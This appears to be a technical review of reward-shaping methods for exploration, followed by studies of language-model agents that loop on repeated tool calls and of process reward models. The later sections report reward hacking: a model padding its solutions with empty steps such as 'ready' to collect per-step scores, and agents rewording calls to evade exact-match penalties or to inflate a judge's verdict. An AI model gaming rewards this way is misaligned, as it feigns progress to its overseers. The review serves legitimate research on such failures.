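In the corridor with a side room next to the goal, an episodic bonus of 0.4 made it worthwhile to visit the room before finishing. Under PBIM, an agent that walks straight to the goal collects 1.58 in bonuses and loses 1.64 on the last step, which is 1.58 after discounting. An agent that visits the side room collects more and loses more. Both are left with only the prize, which is worth 9.61 after the direct walk and 9.41 after the detour.

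The guarantee depends on two assumptions. First, the bonus for a step must not depend on actions the agent takes later. Counts, ICM and RND meet this condition, but *empowerment*, which rewards the agent for how much influence its future actions will have, does not. Second, the episode must end. With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, an agent could watch the noisy television forever at a bonus of 1 per step and collect a discounted total of 100 that is never subtracted. With a limit of 1,000 steps, about 2.3 million would be subtracted at the end, which after discounting would cancel the bonuses for watching.

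PBIM can also neutralise a badly designed shaping reward, such as the one-sided bonus in the corridor, as long as every episode ends.

### How a bonus of 0.01 becomes a penalty of 229

The repayment grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 on the first of 1,000 steps leads to a repayment of

0.01 / 0.99⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 229

on the last. Seen from the first step, the two amounts have the same value. But many agents learn from individual steps, and such an agent loses 229 in whatever state the episode happens to end. If that state is the goal and the prize is 10, the agent may learn to stay away from the goal.

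Forbes and colleagues delay cancelling the bonuses partly on purpose. They argue that the delay makes it hard for the agent to discover that the bonuses are worthless, so the bonuses can guide it in the meantime. The method therefore works best while the agent's estimates are still wrong. The agent loses this guidance if it discovers the cancellation too early and keeps taking detours if it does so too late.

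They also noticed that positive bonuses followed by a large loss lead the agent to value the places it visits early in an episode and avoid those it visits late, which is usually the opposite of what exploration needs. Their normalised version subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, so that the expected shaping reward is about zero on every step, including the last. However, normalising does not shrink the multiplier, so a first bonus just 0.001 above average still changes the last reward of a 1,000-step episode by about 23.

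### Repaying after a delay

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, generalised the idea to *generalized reward matching* (GRM), which lets the designer choose when the agent repays each bonus. The shaping reward at step t is

F′ₜ = Fₜ − Σ mₜ,ᵢ Fᵢ / γᵗ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs over the steps i up to and including t, and mₜ,ᵢ is the share of bonus i that the agent repays at step t. The guarantee holds if the agent repays every bonus exactly once in total and never before receiving it, and if bonuses do not depend on later actions. Forbes and colleagues also proved that GRM can reproduce any potential-based shaping reward that meets their condition for preserving the optimal policies.

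Their experiments use a fixed delay of D steps. The agent receives Fₜ and repays Fₜ₋D / γᴰ, and on the last step it settles everything it still owes. A short delay keeps the repayments small:

| Delay D | Repayment of a 0.01 bonus, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.0101 |
| 10 steps | 0.0111 |
| 100 steps | 0.0273 |
| 999 steps | 229 |

With a delay of zero, an equal penalty cancels each bonus immediately, so the shaping reward is always zero. This preserves the optimal policies but doesn't help the agent, so a designer cannot choose the delay from the guarantee alone.

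With a delay of one step, GRM is conservative shaping with the latest bonus, divided by γ, as the potential. It rewards the agent for moving to a more novel state and penalises it for moving to a more familiar one. Where novelty is roughly constant, the agent loses about 1% of the bonus per step at γ = 0.99, which gives it a slight incentive to leave novel areas.

### Tests in grid worlds

Forbes and colleagues tested both methods in DoorKey, a small grid world where the agent must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The episodic bonus was α/n, where n is the number of times the agent has been in that position during the episode, with or without the key.

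A large enough bonus of this kind makes waiting worthwhile. At γ = 0.995, an agent one step from the goal loses 0.005 by waiting one step. With α = 0.025, waiting on a square it has visited n times earns 0.025/(n + 1), which is more than 0.005 until n reaches 4. With α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, waiting there is never worthwhile.

The table shows the average number of steps to the goal after training and how many million training steps the agent needed to get there.

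| Bonus | Steps to goal, α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | Training (millions) | Steps to goal, α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | Training (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | 2.95 | Not learned | – |
| Raw bonus | 37.3 | 1.46 | 62.0 | 6.07 |
| PBIM | 37.1 | 2.29 | Not learned | – |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 1.67 | 51.2 | 1.26 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 36.2 | 5.39 | 35.7 | 5.86 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 36.9 | 8.71 | 37.5 | 1.67 |
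| GRM, D = 10 | 37.4 | 1.01 | 37.6 | 1.18 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 36.8 | 1.85 | 38.0 | 1.19 |

With the larger bonus, the agent trained on the raw version took 62 steps and the GRM agents took 36 to 38. Normalised PBIM has the same guarantee as GRM, but its agent took about 51 steps at the end of training. PBIM without normalisation did no better than no bonus. Each row appears to come from one training run with 16 copies of the game in parallel, so small differences may be due to chance.

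The second test was cliff walking, where the agent has to walk along a cliff edge to a goal. The task is easy to learn without a bonus, so it tested whether PBIM and GRM could stop an unhelpful RND bonus from doing harm. The best path takes 13 steps. Over ten runs each, the agents with no bonus and with GRM at D = 1 always ended up taking it. The other agents with a bonus took longer on average, especially the one with D = 10 and no normalisation.

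The two papers differ on how much harm the raw bonus did. Forbes and colleagues first reported that agents with plain RND or unnormalised PBIM never reached the goal. In the later paper, the agent with plain RND caught up with the others after about 4,000 of its 5,000 training episodes.

Both papers also included a 50-column version of the cliff, where a bonus ought to help because random moves rarely reach the goal. In the first paper, agents with normalised PBIM earned significantly more than agents with no bonus, but no agent learned a stable policy. In the second, which trained agents for 10,000 episodes, every agent came within about one step of the best path on average, and the agent with no bonus was among the best. These results support the claim that repayment can undo the damage from a bad bonus, but the evidence that it speeds up learning comes mainly from DoorKey.

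### Fading the bonus out

*Policy-invariant explicit shaping* (PIES) followed the discovery of an error in an earlier method by Harutyunyan and colleagues, which turns any advice into a potential that the agent learns during training. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that this method can change the optimal policy, contrary to what Harutyunyan and colleagues had believed. The learned potential depends on the action as well as the state, so it shifts the estimates for different actions by different amounts. On a grid of four squares, with advice that rewarded moves away from the goal, the agent settled on a suboptimal policy.

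Adding the current potential back to the estimates before choosing an action restores the guarantee that the optimal policy is unchanged. But when Behboudian and colleagues gave the corrected agent good advice, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The potential keeps changing while the agent learns it, so the amount added back no longer matches the amount that shaped the earlier rewards. In this case, the mismatch biased the agent against the recommended actions.

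PIES leaves the task reward alone. The agent learns one estimate, Q(s, a), from the task reward and another, A(s, a), from the advice or bonus. It then picks the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + ξA(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. After that, the agent acts on Q alone, so it will find the optimal policy if an ordinary learner starting from that point would find it in the time remaining.

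With good advice, PIES beat the unaided agent on the 20 by 20 grid (50 runs) and at balancing a pole (30 runs). With bad advice on the four-square grid, it still found the best path. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit the advice, so that bad advice faded over 5 episodes and good advice over 50. A designer who adds a novelty bonus usually does not know in advance whether it will be good or bad advice.

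### Shaping on what the agent knows

Lidayan and colleagues object to taking back a novelty bonus at the end of an episode, because what the agent has learned remains useful afterwards. Their method, *BAMDP shaping*, keeps the conservative form but assigns the potential to the agent's knowledge. (BAMDP stands for Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, a description of a task in which the state includes everything the agent has observed so far.) If h is the history of all training up to now and h′ is the same history with one more step, the shaping reward is

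F = γφ(h′) − φ(h)

Let φ be the number of different positions the agent has visited in the corridor. An agent that has visited two positions and enters a third earns 0.99 × 3 − 2 = 0.97, while another step between the first two earns −0.02. Once the agent has visited all six, every step earns −0.06.

The stronger of the method's two guarantees concerns *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which a program searches for a learning procedure that will do well on a whole family of tasks. Over the lifetime of any such procedure, the shaping rewards add up to −φ(h₀), where h₀ is the initial history, so the best procedure stays the best. Lidayan and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping reward can guarantee this for every family of tasks.

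For an ordinary agent, the guarantee is weaker. Over an episode of N steps, the bonus adds γᴺφ(h at the end) − φ(h at the start) to the return, and the policy can affect only the first term. If φ never decreases and is bounded above, it converges, so the best policy for the shaped reward eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal for the task and stays there. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

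The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. In the corridor, an agent that knows every position could avoid some of the 0.06 deductions by finishing early. To remove this effect, the program adds up the shaping rewards for the rest of the episode and gives the agent the total on the last step.

### Bandits, levers and Mountain Car

Lidayan and colleagues tested the stronger guarantee on a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers that pay out with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. The learning procedure had ten pulls to work out which lever was better. They set φ to the number of times it had pulled whichever lever paid out first. Over ten runs, using φ helped the search find good procedures sooner, and the search still ended with the best one. When they gave the same count directly as a reward, the search settled on a procedure that stuck with the first lever to pay out,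 even when that was the worse lever.

In a related test, an ordinary agent chose among 100 levers. One lever gave a reward of 10 each time, and the others gave nothing. With φ equal to the number of levers tried, the agent explored more than it did without shaping and then kept pulling the rewarded lever. With a bonus for the variety of its last ten pulls, it alternated between the rewarded lever and useless ones, because this gave it more reward and bonus combined. These results come from 32 runs of each version.

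In Mountain Car, the researchers compared three uses of the car's distance from the lowest point of the valley, with ten runs each. Rewarding distance directly led the agent to avoid the goal, because finishing would stop the reward. Conservative shaping with distance as the potential left the optimal policy unchanged but did not help the agent learn, possibly because each rewarded climb was soon followed by a penalised roll back down. When the potential was instead the greatest distance so far in training, slightly smoothed, rolling back did not reduce it, and the agent learned to reach the goal sooner.

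Many novelty bonuses have no natural potential that only rises. Prediction error, for example, rises and falls as the agent moves around. Lidayan and colleagues suggest splitting it into conservative shaping, based on how unfamiliar each state is to a fixed model, and BAMDP shaping, based on the best accuracy so far on a fixed set of examples. Random static cannot keep raising that accuracy, so watching static brings no lasting reward.

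They tested this on a row of eight states with a noisy television near the start and a reward at the far end. Over 20 runs, the agent with an ordinary prediction-error bonus learned to watch the television, while the agent with the converted bonus found the reward sooner than one with no bonus. The unfamiliarity scores were 0 at the start, 1 in the next three states and 3 in the last four, so the potential also guided the agent towards the goal. The accuracy part also helped on its own, which is better evidence that the conversion works without such a hint from the designer.

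### Correcting only the bonuses that change a choice

PBIM and GRM cancel the whole bonus, although much of it may be harmless. *Action-dependent optimality-preserving shaping* (ADOPS), which Forbes and colleagues introduced in 2025, changes the bonus only where it would alter the agent's preference. The agent keeps separate estimates for the task and the bonus. Let V_R(s) and V_F(s) be the task return and bonus return it expects from state s under its current policy, and let Q_R(s, a) be the task return it expects after action a. For an action that brings a bonus F and leads to state s′, define

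G = V_R(s) + V_F(s) − (Q_R(s, a) + F + γV_F(s′))

G is the amount by which the combined return from the action falls short of what the agent expects from the state. The program then adds a correction to the bonus:

min(0, G − ε) if Q_R(s, a) is below V_R(s)

max(0, G) otherwise

where ε is a tiny positive number. An action that is worse than the current policy for the task must stay worse once the bonus is included, and one that is at least as good must stay at least as good.

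In the corridor with the side room, an agent at the last position before the goal can finish immediately and earn the prize of 10 plus a novelty bonus of 0.4, or 10.40 in total. If it visits the side room first, the delay lowers the prize's value to 9.80, but the agent also collects a bonus of 0.40 for the side room and one worth 0.39 for reaching the goal later, or 10.59 in total. ADOPS reduces the side room's bonus from 0.40 to just under 0.21, which makes the detour slightly worse than finishing immediately. If the original bonus had been 0.1, the detour would already have been worse, and ADOPS would have left the bonus unchanged.

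The ideal version of ADOPS uses the values of the optimal policy and preserves the optimal policies exactly. It does not need episodes to end or bonuses to be independent of later actions. It also permits shaping that PBIM and GRM do not, such as a bonus equal to the task reward, which doubles every return. But an agent that already knew the optimal values would not need a bonus.

The practical version uses the values of the current policy. Forbes and colleagues prove that it works if those values are exact and training ends only in a *stable* policy, roughly one that no change to a single action in a single state would clearly improve. In a real agent, the values are estimates from a neural network that is still learning. Forbes and colleagues handle this by assuming that the estimates converge and their errors stay within bounds.

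Exact values for the current policy can still hinder exploration. In the room with the eight-press door and the side exit worth 8, suppose a display counts the presses, so that each one earns a novelty bonus that could draw the agent towards the door. An agent that has learned to take the side exit correctly estimates that pressing once and then leaving would earn only 7.92, so ADOPS cuts the bonus until pressing looks worse than leaving. Always leaving is not a stable policy, because after seven presses an eighth is clearly better, but the agent can discover this only by pressing seven times.

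### Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes and colleagues then compared PBIM, GRM, PIES and ADOPS on Montezuma's Revenge, with RND as the bonus and PPO as the learning algorithm. They plotted the average scores during training and tested the differences for statistical significance. The p-values in the table give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

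| Method | Runs | Score compared with plain RND (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM, with and without normalisation | 1 each | Never scored a point |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 10 | Lower (p = 0.009) |
| GRM, D = 1 | 10 | Lower (p = 0.031) |
| PIES | 20 | Lower, not quite significant (p = 0.059) |
| ADOPS | 20 | Higher, but not reported as significant |
| ADOPS with the correction phased in | 20 | Higher (p = 0.038) |
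| The same with half the bonus | 20 | Higher, but not reported as significant |

None of the three earlier methods beat the raw bonus. PBIM failed because episodes can last 4,500 steps. At γ = 0.99, an episode that long multiplies the first bonus by more than 10¹⁹ when PBIM subtracts it at the end. Forbes and colleagues observed rewards of that size in training. The agent's policy converged almost at once on doing nothing, and the agent stood still from then on, stuck in an unrewarded loop. PBIM had worked in DoorKey, where episodes last at most 640 steps, which limits the multiplier to about 620.

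The researchers tried a wide range of delays for GRM in single runs and found that shorter ones were consistently better, so they used D = 1. In DoorKey, D = 10 had been the most reliable choice. Like the best bonus weight, the best delay apparently depends on the task.

PIES did well at first. The researchers had adapted it to shrink the bonus itself to zero by halfway through training. As the bonus approached zero, the score fell rapidly and never recovered. Once the bonus reached zero, the agent's reward had the same optimal policy as the game, but the agent apparently still needed the bonus to keep learning.

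The most successful method starts with the raw bonus and raises the weight on the ADOPS correction from 0 to 1 during training, because the value estimates are poor at the beginning. Its guarantee is therefore delayed, and for much of training the bonus can still change which policy is best. This is consistent with the door example, where an early correction would have removed the incentive to explore.

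These results do not contradict the theorems, which concern only the best policy. No method in this comparison is known to have come close to the best policy for Montezuma's Revenge. In practice, the results depended on whether the rewards stayed at a manageable size and kept guiding the agent towards places it had not explored.

ADOPS clearly outperformed PIES (p < 0.0001), but it outperformed plain RND less clearly. Only one of three versions was significantly better than RND, and p = 0.038 is weak evidence when there are three chances to find a difference. The gain may also have little to do with preserving the optimal policy. PIES did well early on, when it was effectively RND with a smaller bonus, and the version of ADOPS with half the bonus learned fastest. Forbes and colleagues concluded that the standard weight for RND is probably too high, but they did not test plain RND with a lower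 weight, which might score as high as the corrected versions.

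## Language-model agents that repeat tool calls

An agent built on a language model acts through *tool calls*, commands such as web searches or database queries that return text. These agents often repeat a call and receive the same text again. The repeat usually earns no reward. Rewriting a bonus so that it preserves the optimal policy does not help here, because the task reward already favours finishing.

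### The same call with the same result

The fullest study of these loops is *DeLoop*, which researchers at Google and several universities published in October 2026. Step t counts as a repeat if

(κ(aₜ), oₜ) = (κ(aᵢ), oᵢ) for some earlier step i

where aₜ is the call, oₜ is the text it returns, and κ puts calls into a standard form so that spacing and the order of arguments do not matter. The *loop rate* is the share of runs with at least one repeat. The same-result penalty uses the same condition, so asking a server again and getting a new answer does not count.

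Most of the tests use CodeGym, which turns programming puzzles into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. In one task, the agent must count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searches for an unvisited server and gets the position (3, 0). It should then mark that server as visited, but it repeats the search twice and gets the same position each time because nothing has changed. CodeGym checks only the final answer and allows 30 rounds, so each repeat earns no reward and uses up a round.

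Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, looped in 29.0% of runs on 300 test tasks even though its input contained the full history, including the earlier call. Missing information therefore cannot explain those loops.

### Compressed histories

Long tasks produce more text than the model can take as input, so the software around the agent replaces older steps with a summary. In the standard test, this happens once the history exceeds 4,096 tokens. The same model writes the summary, and the six most recent messages stay unchanged. With summarization, the loop rate rises to 57.3%, or to 64.7% with a limit of 2,048 tokens. Larger models are affected too. On the 139 tasks long enough to trigger a summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 33.1% of runs without summarization and 61.9% with it.

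To test whether the lost record caused the repetition, the researchers took 300 compressed histories, each ending just before Qwen3-8B chose an action. They made two versions of each, one with the agent's most recent call and its result, and one without. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing.

A further test examined 150 points where the agent had actually looped, and varied what the history contained about the repeated call.

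| History | Agent issues the call |
|---|---|
| Ends before the call first ran | 73.7% |
| Same, plus a note that the agent proposed the call | 73.9% |
| Same, plus a note that also gives the result | 29.0% |
| Ends just after the call first ran | 4.9% |
| Full history up to the loop | 16.5% |
| Full history with the record of the call deleted | 53.3% |

The agent uses its history, but less reliably as more steps follow the call. A small chance of repeating a call at each step also adds up over a run. If the chance were 3.3% per step, about a third of 12-step runs would contain at least one repeat.

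Loop rates were still between 52.0% and 62.7% when summaries included an explicit list or trace of past actions. Under standard summarisation, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that was still in the input word for word. In another 32.1%, every repeated call had already been summarised. Better summaries could at most prevent the loops in this second group.

### How training can produce repetition

Some of the repetition may come from how models learn to reason. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems with one attempt at each. They then gave it five attempts and asked it to try again after every wrong answer. On about 70% of the problems it failed, the model gave the same wrong answer all five times.

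Their explanation is that training on single attempts concentrates probability on one answer. If q(y) is the probability of answer y, two independent attempts match with probability

Σ q(y)² ≥ e⁻ᴴ

where H is the entropy of the answers. As entropy falls, repetition becomes unavoidable unless the model takes account of the feedback. A model that gives its favourite answer 90% of the time, whatever has gone before, gives it five times running in 59% of cases. Training on single attempts never punishes this, because the model never sees a second attempt.

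Training over several turns can itself cause repetition. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on a choice between two levers, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a slippery grid called Frozen Lake, and WebShop. On the levers and Sokoban, the agents' performance improved at first and then collapsed. In the lever task, their reasoning was varied early on, but later they gave nearly the same response every time. The researchers call this the *Echo Trap*.

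The model can get stuck repeating a phrase because it learns from its own attempts. A phrase that happens to precede a reward becomes more likely, so the next batch of attempts contains more of it and fewer alternatives. Training cannot reinforce a better line of reasoning that no longer appears in the batch.

The arithmetic of a common training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), can aggravate the problem. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and adjusts the model according to

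advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 attempts succeed, but one earns 0.9 instead of 1 because of a formatting slip. Its reward is nearly 4 standard deviations below average, which gives it the same advantage as if it had failed and earned 0. Trivial differences can therefore dominate the update when the attempts are almost identical.

The spread of rewards often shrank before the average reward collapsed. On Frozen Lake with PPO, the spread dropped sharply at training step 40, and the average collapsed at step 90. Once the size of the updates spiked, agents usually did not recover.

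Wang and colleagues addressed the trap by training mainly on starting situations where the agent's rewards varied most and by changing how the algorithm limits its updates. They did not penalise repetition. In the Frozen Lake runs with PPO, keeping the most variable 75% of situations delayed the collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping the most variable half prevented it throughout the experiment.

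The Echo Trap does not fully explain repeated tool calls. It mainly concerns similar reasoning across many attempts, whereas a loop repeats a call within one attempt. Qwen3-8B also looped on CodeGym before the researchers trained it on any CodeGym task.

### Blockers, penalties and preference pairs

*DeLoop* compares several remedies using Qwen3-8B, with the same 300 tasks and compression for each. One remedy is a blocker that rejects any call the agent has already made and returns the earlier result with a warning. Another is a penalty that deducts reward for each repeated step during GRPO training.

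The remaining method, also called DeLoop, uses *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same input. Each pair comes from one of the agent's own runs:

1. The input x is the history just before a repeated call.
2. The rejected response y⁻ is the repeated call.
3. The preferred response y⁺ is the first later action in the run that is neither a repeat nor the same call.

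In the server task, the rejected response is the repeated search and the preferred one is the command that marks the server as visited. If the agent never escapes its loop, there is no pair. Training then minimises

−log σ(β [log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x))])

where π₀ is the original model, π is the model in training, β is 0.05, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Nobody has to label which runs succeeded, and 82.6% of the 8,000 pairs came from runs that failed.

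| Remedy | Runs with a loop | Success | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 |
| Token repetition penalty of 1.2 | 65.7% | 29.0% | 16.9 |
| Reminder when the agent is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 |
| Duplicate blocker | 5.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 |
| Penalty for each repeated step | 15.0% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| Preference pairs | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 |
| Preference pairs from several environments | 10.1% | 30.3% | 5.9 |
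| Full history, no remedy | 29.0% | 31.7% | 12.2 |

The blocker's low figure counts only the calls that ran. With the blocker, the agent still proposed a call it had already made in 71.3% of tasks, compared with 69.8% without it, and used almost as many steps. The blocker is also riskier than the penalty because it refuses repeated calls without checking whether the result would be new. For example, an agent polling a server with the blocker on would receive "pending" forever.

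Penalising repeated tokens during writing did not reduce loops, perhaps because a useful next call often needs the same tokens as a repeated one.

Neither the per-step penalty nor the pairs reward success, so both risk teaching the agent to give up. Success held up in the tests, but training on the pairs at a higher learning rate produced an agent that looped in only 0.7% of runs and succeeded in 19.3%, taking 1.6 steps per task.

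### Fewer loops or less activity?

A proposition in the paper quantifies the link between looping and inactivity. Suppose at least a fraction δ of an agent's actions after compression are repeats, whatever its input. If the agent averages at most ε repeats per task, it can average at most ε/δ working actions after compression. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.2, the limit is two actions. To do more without looping, the agent must get better at telling repeats from new actions.

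The agent trained on pairs took fewer than a third as many steps, and it also looped less at the same stage of a run. Among steps 5 to 9, the share of repeats fell from 22.3% to 4.1%.

The trained agent also made fewer useful repeat calls, meaning those that returned something new. These fell from 10.6% of steps to 5.8%, or from about 1.6 per task to 0.3 when multiplied by the average run length. Useless repeats fell further, from about 3.7 per task to 0.1. Researchers also tested both agents at 80 points where trying again was reasonable because an earlier repeat had returned a new result. The original agent repeated the call in 51.7% of samples and the trained agent in 36.1%.

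### What a better alternative adds

A test at 250 loop points from new tasks gives little evidence that the pairs teach the agent how to recover, even though each pair includes an action that got it out of a loop, whereas a penalty only marks a call as bad.

| Next action | Original agent | Penalty | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the call | 15.6% | 5.6% | 6.0% |
| Takes the recorded way out | 20.8% | 18.8% | 19.2% |
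| Submits a final answer | 3.6% | 26.0% | 24.0% |

Both methods taught the agent to avoid repeating the tool call and often to answer instead, but neither made it more likely to choose the recorded action for ending the repetition.

DPO rewards only the difference between the two responses, so the preferred action can become less likely during training as long as the repeated call falls further. In the training logs, the gap widened because the average log-probability of the repeated call fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while that of the preferred action fell only from −44.0 to −51.1.

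Yet the choice of alternative mattered. When the researchers replaced each preferred action with one from an unrelated pair, the loop rate fell only to 36.1%. The model could probably tell the two actions in such a pair apart by noticing which one fitted the situation, without learning anything about repetition. Another control used a random action from the agent's own history and left the loop rate at 41.9%, but it may have encouraged repetition because the agent had already taken that action.

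Imitating the preferred actions without rejecting the repeats also worked less well, with a loop rate of 37.7%. Pairing a repeat with a good alternative most plausibly helps because it isolates repetition as the fault, even if the agent does not learn to copy the alternative. The gap between 15.0% for the penalty and 6.1% for the pairs is weaker evidence, because the two methods also differ in algorithm and training data, and the penalty result comes from one evaluation run.

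### Does looping cause failure?

In all six Qwen and Gemini models compared, runs with loops failed more often than runs without them, on average 59.5% of the time against 33.4%. Loops may use up the steps needed to finish, or agents may loop on tasks they would have failed anyway.

At the size of Qwen3-8B, looping seems to be mainly a sign that the agent is already failing. Qwen3-8B failed in 84.9% of runs with a loop and 67.7% of runs without one. If loops caused the whole difference, cutting the loop rate by 51.2 points should have raised success by about 8.8 points, but success rose by only 0.8. On the 164 tasks where the trained agent answered within four steps on average, it solved 30.1% of runs and took an average of 2.7 steps, while the original agent solved the same share but took 13.0. Loops and successes both increased with the token repetition penalty, although that comparison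 rests on one run.

Larger models gained more from training on pairs from their own runs:

| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7% | 26.0% | 49.7% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% |

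For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation predicts a gain of 7.1 points, almost exactly the 7.2 observed. A larger model may solve more tasks with the steps it saves. With 300 tasks, each success rate has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so gains of about 7 points at two model sizes are probably real, but their exact values are uncertain.

Fewer loops alone cannot explain the gain in success rate. When Qwen3-14B was trained on 8,000 pairs from Qwen3-8B, its loop rate fell even further, to 9.3%, but its success rate was 44.3%, slightly below where it started. The gain must also depend on what the agent learned to do instead of looping, and pairs from a weaker model may teach it to stop too soon.

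Results outside CodeGym are mixed. The next table shows Qwen3-8B's results before and after training on pairs from several environments. Open-AgentRL runs ALFWorld tasks through different software, AppWorld simulates everyday apps, and ScienceWorld simulates school science experiments.

| Environment | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 55.2% | 27.6% | 37.3% | 38.1% |
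| Open-AgentRL | 79.0% | 73.5% | 43.9% | 45.5% |
| AppWorld | 73.7% | 40.9% | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| ScienceWorld | 96.5% | 83.5% | 3.5% | 1.5% |

Success rates fell in AppWorld and ScienceWorld, the two environments that supplied no training pairs. The drops were small in percentage points, but the ScienceWorld agent had few successes to begin with and lost more than half of them. Transfer can also improve success, as when Qwen3-32B, trained only on CodeGym pairs, rose from 33.6% to 42.5% on ALFWorld.

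### Penalties for repeated answers and redundant calls

Liu and colleagues responded to repeated answers by training over several attempts, with "try again" as the only feedback. Their reward for an episode is

R = γᵗ − λ(1 − E/T)

if the agent answers correctly on attempt t, and only the penalty term if it never does. Here T is the number of attempts, E is the number of different answers among them, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Five identical wrong answers cost 0.8λ, and five different ones cost nothing.

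Penalising repetition is unusually safe here because the episode ends at the first correct answer, so any repeated answer has already proved wrong. But λ can still be too large. With γ = 0.5, an agent that repeats one wrong answer and then succeeds on its third attempt earns 0.125 − λ/3. If λ is above 0.375, this is negative, and the agent would have earned more by giving five different wrong answers.

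During training, the share of different answers rose from 80% to over 90%. The penalty may have helped, but practice with feedback could have produced the same change. Across several attempts, the 3-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 88.5% of the mathematics problems, compared with 79.7% for the model trained on single attempts. In a separate comparison, setting γ to 0.5 cut the number of actions by about 10% relative to a constant reward, without reducing success.

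For tool calls, Li, Hu and Wang (2025), in *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, propose Reinforcement Learning with Tool-use Rewards (RLTR). A second language model judges N times whether the agent has made all the calls the question requires. A badly formatted run earns −1, and any other run earns

share of "complete" verdicts − λ × (calls identical to the previous call) − μ × (incorrect calls)

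where λ and μ set the sizes of the penalties. This is a streak penalty with K = 2, so an agent that alternates between the same search and the same calculation escapes it.

The penalty has a clearer purpose here than on CodeGym, because repetition can raise the reward if the judge mistakes a long list of calls for thorough work. With λ = 0.1, a redundant call would still increase the expected reward after the penalty if it raised the expected share of "complete" verdicts by more than 0.1.

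RLTR raised Qwen3-8B's completeness score on ordinary questions to 82.7%, compared with 69.6% after training on final answers. Li and colleagues did not test the reward without the repetition penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown. The number of tool calls rose during training, so the penalties did not make the agent stop using its tools.

That danger applies to models that already call tools too rarely. In *Perceive, Interact, Reason*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined map and image tasks that GPT-5 could solve with tools. An untrained 8-billion-parameter Qwen model skipped a necessary call in 59.0% of its failures on these tasks and was misled by tool output in 30.7%. Their reward penalises repeated text rather than repeated calls.

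### Rewording the call

An agent can avoid any exact-match penalty by changing a word. If it searches for "Beijing weather" and then "weather in Beijing", the penalty doesn't apply, even if the results are the same. RLTR could encourage this because its instructions to the judge require the agent to change the parameters and try again after an unsatisfactory result. Retrying this way is often sensible, but an exact-match rule treats a better query the same as a cosmetic change.

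The pairs in *DeLoop* have a similar gap, because a reworded call that returns the same text does not count as a repeat and so can serve as the preferred response. The researchers therefore counted near-duplicates, meaning calls to the same tool with slightly different arguments, or with different arguments but the same result. These fell from 34.3% of actions to 19.0% after training, so there is no sign the agent learned to disguise its loops. *DeLoop* does not report this count for the agent trained with the per-step penalty, which had more opportunity to learn this by trial and error.

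When the researchers treated results that were at least 90% similar as identical while choosing pairs, the loop rate fell from 6.1% to 3.0%, but success also fell, from 25.9% to 20.0%. With the full history, near-duplicate calls were more common in tasks that the original agent solved. Many were probably useful attempts to look at the same problem slightly differently.

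## Repeated reasoning steps under process rewards

A language-model agent usually earns nothing by repeating a tool call, but a model that solves mathematics problems in writing can earn a lot of reward by repeating a reasoning step if its training reward includes a score for every step. A second model, called a *process reward model*, assigns these scores. Designers use them because a reward for the final answer alone does not show where a long solution went wrong. If the training program sums the scores, however, each further step that looks sound increases the reward, even if it only repeats an earlier step.

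### How padding came to pay

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small open model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems. The model earned a reward for a correct final answer and a score between 0 and 1 for each step. During training, its answers grew longer and had more steps, until some steps contained only one word or an emoji.

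In one problem, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence beginning 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. Its answer began with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", and the first five steps scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps such as "ready" and "nothing" still scored 0.12 and 0.13, and the whole answer received a reward of 146.42. In the main experiments, the reward for a correct answer was 5, so 42 steps at 0.12 would earn as much as solving the problem.

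How Gao and colleagues trained the scorer may explain why useless steps scored so well. For each step in a sample solution, another model tried eight times to finish the solution from that point. The step counted as correct if any attempt reached the right answer. A copy of an earlier step does not prevent the model from finishing, so it can count as correct even though it adds nothing.

### Clip and Delta

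Gao and colleagues proposed two rules that stop the total from growing with the number of steps. Let sₖ be the score of step k in an answer of K steps. *Clip* replaces each score with

min(sₖ − η, 0)

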